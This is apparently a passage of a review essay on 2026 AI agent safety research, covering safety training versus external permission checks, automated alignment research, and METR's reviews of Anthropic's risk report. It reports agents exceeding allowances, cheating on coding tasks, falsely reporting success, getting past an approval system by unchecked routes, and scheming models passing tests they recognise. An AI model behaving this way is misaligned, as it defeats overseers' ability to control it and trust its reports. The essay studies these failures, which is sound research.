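The weakness of this measure is that it would be 100% even if the helpfulness training had done nothing. That training did make the agents somewhat more helpful and less safe, but Plaut has not ruled out that it was too weak. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, as one would also expect if the helpfulness training had little effect.

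Across all training methods, safer agents were generally less helpful, even when Plaut trained for safety and helpfulness together. The training data did include runs that were both safe and helpful, such as ones where an agent looked up missing information before acting.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly durable safety in an agent that operates a computer through its screen. After training on examples that included safe behavior, the agent avoided completing harmful actions in 66.3% of tests. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks lowered this to 64.3%, while success at ordinary tasks rose from 49.7% to 54.2%. An agent trained only on ordinary tasks avoided completing harmful actions in 6.7% of tests.

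These results seem to conflict with those of *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, where training on work reward made agents much less safe. The likely reason is that those tasks rewarded breaking the rules. In Plaut's data, helpfulness was almost unrelated to safety, so training for helpfulness did not consistently favor unsafe behavior. Kang and colleagues' later training rewarded ordinary tasks and was not designed to reward unsafe shortcuts. In Baines and colleagues' voyage experiment, a few examples that went against the charter were enough to override it, which also fits this explanation. Safety training may therefore survive a good deal of neutral training but not training that rewards violations.

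### Enforcing limits from outside

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training is the wrong place to look for this kind of safety. A recipe for a weapon is dangerous whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to recognize it from the text. Deleting a customer's account is different, because it is harmful or harmless depending on what the user has authorized. An action a is safe in this respect only if

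authority used by a ⊆ authority granted

meaning that everything the action does falls within what the user allowed. Li and Zhao say that the right-hand side is missing from the text the model reads, so no amount of training can teach the model to respect it. They would instead have a separate program hold the list of permissions and check every action before it happens. This program would enforce least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires.

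Li and Zhao draw their evidence from three earlier studies. Models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other data learned to react to suspicious words. Some of these models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. One deleted accounts in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as a routine test, although the original model refused the example that Li and Zhao describe. In *FORTIS* (2026), leading models often used more authority than a task needed, even when nobody was attacking them. Li and Zhao suggest that models may choose broad tools because these require fewer details, such as which folder to search.

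These are good reasons to distrust training that teaches a model to refuse whatever looks suspicious, but a model may still be able to learn limits if developers put the missing information into the text. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* stated the request allowance in the instructions, and the trained agent used more requests when the allowance grew and fewer when it shrank. This is hard to explain if the agent had learned only to react to certain words. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labeling tools with their level of authority made agents less likely to choose needlessly powerful ones, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not.

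In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use no more authority than each task required. On 200 tasks of kinds not seen in training, the trained model finished safely in all 1,020 attempts, compared with 689 for the original model. This model came from the best of three training runs, which scored 98% on a smaller set of tasks, while the other two scored 86%. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission checks, not in place of them.

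Li and Zhao's argument is stronger where nobody has stated the limits, or where an attacker can insert text that appears to extend them. Training also doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits. The trained agent in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* still exceeded its allowance in 8% of attempts. A server that stopped answering at the limit would have prevented all of these violations.

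Outside checks can fail too. Tu and Tu describe an automatic approval system for Anthropic's coding agent. The system missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what users had asked for. In an outside test, it missed up to 81%, partly because the agent could make the same change by a route the system did not check. Li and Zhao want to avoid relying on a model's judgment, as this system does, but a mechanical check must also cover every route to a forbidden result.

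Some rules are hard to express as permissions. Vaid's agents had permission to write code, and they cheated mostly by writing the wrong code. The agent that guessed the drug dose had permission to update the record. A permission check would have allowed both, so these cases need an agent that follows the purpose of its instructions, or a separate check on the result.

Someone also has to decide what the agent is permitted to do. A request limit takes one number, but Li and Zhao list specifying authority for open-ended tasks among the problems they have not solved. The people assigning a difficult task may not know in advance what it will require. The agent can't finish if they grant too little authority, but if they grant extra to make sure it can, they are again relying on what it learned in training.

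## Trusting AI with safety research that nobody can check

When an agent exceeds a request limit, someone can find out later by reading the log. But companies might also hand over work where there is nothing to check the result against, such as judging whether a more capable model is safe to use. A leading proposal is to train AI systems on research tasks whose results people can check, then rely on them for safety research that people can't check.

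Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a version of this plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) and argue that it could fail even if the AI systems are not trying to undermine it.

### The plan and the case for it

The plan has three stages:

1. A company builds agents that can write code, run experiments and look for faults in models. It confirms that the agents are not scheming, which here means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
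2. The agents help to gather evidence on whether the next generation is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, that generation joins the work and helps to assess the one after it.
3. People hand over more of the research each time. They hand over the main responsibility once the agents are better than people at every relevant task.

Jan Leike, Joshua Clymer and Joe Carlsmith have written about similar plans. These plans are appealing partly because nobody has to work out how to align a vastly superhuman system in one go. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor may be able to do the extra research needed to align it. AI agents can also produce research much faster than people. If companies use AI to speed up the development of new models, safety research that relies on people alone may fall behind.

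The plan also depends on skills carrying over from research that can be checked to research that can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the hope that skills learned through reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to other kinds of work. Some earlier results fit this hope. Hase and colleagues' models answered hard questions better after training on easy ones, and OpenAI's training on health conversations made a model cheat less in coding.

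AI agents can already do some of the safety research that people can check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced all ten significantly and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

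This is good evidence that agents can improve safety when people have already decided how to measure it. But the agents did not have to decide whether the benchmarks measured the right thing, or whether a model that did well on them was safe enough to use.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bowkis and colleagues argue as follows:

1. The plan needs an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming. The estimate must be low, and it must be calibrated, so that risks estimated at 1% turn out to be real about 1% of the time.
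2. Making this estimate requires judgements that people get systematically wrong.
3. Agents that learn from people's judgements will make mistakes that people tend not to notice.
4. These mistakes will probably be harder to find than the ones in human research.
5. Later experience can't be relied on to correct them before they do serious harm.
6. Agents must therefore make these judgements well the first time, and training them on human approval is not enough.

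The second premise uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success, while fuzzy tasks don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The worrying tasks are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, because people can't reliably judge the results.

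Many safety research tasks have results that nobody can check directly. For example, nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it a real chance to. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and lie detectors, and have to judge how well the results predict the model's behavior in real use. This can be difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly perfectly on honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave, but these were like the ones in its training, so the score may not reflect how it behaves in real use.

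Models already do some fuzzy tasks well, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues explain this without assuming that skill spreads from checkable work. Readers can usually recognize good writing, so developers can train models directly on similar tasks, using feedback from people or the model's own criticism. A model's good writing therefore doesn't show that it can learn a task for which good feedback is unavailable.

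For the fourth premise, they give five reasons:

- Training favors research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss. A model that has learned to please its grader would make this worse.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
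- Agents with the same weights and training are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.
- Reviewers may have to hurry through a much larger volume of research.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may be too difficult for people to follow.

These reasons are plausible, but the paper does not compare error rates in human and AI research. It cites results from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers knew these tasks were impossible, so they could easily recognize the failures. The results show that models may mislead people when the models can't do a task, but they don't measure how often reviewers would miss such behavior.

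The fifth premise is probably the most open to dispute. 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a mistaken safety assessment could be more harmful, because a company might release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

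But a minor incident might expose a misaligned model before it causes serious harm. The paper acknowledges that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because their intentions appear in their reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive. Much therefore depends on whether such warnings keep appearing until models are capable of serious harm, and whether companies act on them.

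### An assessment with correct parts and a wrong conclusion

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper it relies on is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each reporting a different test that its successor passed. A model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test, and each paper reports this correctly. Before the tests, researchers thought there was a 20% chance that the successor was scheming.

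If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. If the successor passes them all, the probability that it is scheming falls from 20% to about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a scheming model can recognize tests of this kind, in which case it passes every one. If it can't, it passes each test with a probability of 37.5%. Its overall chance of passing any one test is

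0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5

as each paper reports. But its chance of passing all ten is now about 20%. The probability that the successor is scheming, given that it passed them all, is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 4.8%

This is about 200 times the first estimate. A reviewer could check each paper separately and find nothing wrong, because the mistake was treating the ten results as independent. Another 90 papers on tests with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 4.8%.

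Comparing the papers two at a time might also miss connections between them. If someone flips two coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

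An agent could pick out a few key papers to leave people with less evidence to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which helps with the dependencies they know about.

### Predicting what carries over, or splitting up the task

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for these judgements. One is to train them on an easier task and rely on generalization to the harder one. For example, developers might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably score such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. An agent that does this well may have learned what makes models honest, or only what makes them pass those tests.

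To find out what the agent learned, researchers would need either a theory of generalization good enough to predict it or a reliable way to judge the experiments the agent designs. The paper describes skills fading between training and use as a smaller concern, since developers can keep training on new cases as they arise. But this works only if someone can score those cases, so it is little help with judgements that nobody can check.

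The other way, called scalable oversight, is to split a hard judgement into parts that people can check. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue about an answer until a person needs to settle only one disputed point. Researchers could use these methods to train an agent directly, or to check whether training on an easier task had worked.

Some parts will still have no clear answer. For example, a person may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a new model, and experts may disagree. Splitting the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known how often this is true in safety research. The answers also have to be combined. Existing methods mostly assume that this is straightforward, as it is when each step of an argument follows from the last. They have no good way yet to combine uncertain answers that depend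 on one another, so they could repeat the error in the example of the ten papers.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies already publish overall safety assessments, and AI systems have a small part in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. The assessment combines several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. One of its stated limitations is that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several of these kinds of evidence at once.

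METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

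Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions.

A simple calculation shows why their conclusion doesn't carry over to more capable models:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(capable of it) × P(safeguards fail)

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold, so the risk is their product. If the three are 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If a later model's chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe is 80% instead of 1%, and the other two stay the same, the risk is 4%, or 80 times as high. The other two may also rise, because a more capable model could be better at hiding misalignment or getting around safeguards. Anthropic says another limitation of its assessment is that capabilities and behavior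 could change suddenly with scale.

Limits on capability can also disappear quickly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on a different danger, that a model might automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because later evidence indicated that the model could not do this. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it still considered the risk of catastrophe low.

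This is a particular problem for the proposal to automate safety research, which needs very capable agents. Once agents can do the research, limited capability is no longer much of a reason to trust them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) is very worried about future models, even though he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned".

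### Tests with known but withheld answers

Researchers could test the proposal on questions whose answers they know and the agent does not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the agent's training data ends. Researchers might give an agent the notes and early results of a project, ask whether a safety method would still work on a larger model, and compare its answer with what happened.

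To show that skills carry over, the experiment would have to compare the same agent before and after training on checkable tasks. It should also include judgements of increasing difficulty, since an improvement on the easiest ones might fade on harder ones, as it did in Kordi and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could also ask agents to estimate the probability of several related events, to see whether they treat connected evidence as independent. Or one team could hide errors in a collection of papers to see whether another team, with help from agents, can find them.

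In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still listed these tests as future work. Chen and colleagues' experiment later that year was only a partial step, because it did not test whether the agents could judge how safe a model was. A closer parallel is the research mathematics test described earlier, which asks models to prove statements now known to be false.

Good results would support the proposal, but they would have limits. Questions with settled answers may be easier to judge than open ones. Older models can be tested on more finished research because their training data ends earlier, but they are weaker than the agents that would do the work.

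Small risks are especially hard to confirm. If an agent assessed 300 past cases and never wrongly called a model safe, researchers could be 95% confident only that its error rate on such cases was below about 1%. Confirming the 0.02% rate in the ten-paper example would take more than 12,000 cases without an error.

Publishing the evidence behind an assessment could help catch errors that such tests miss. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that scientists with different backgrounds and incentives can reach their own conclusions.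 They may be more likely to question an assumption that everyone inside a company shares.
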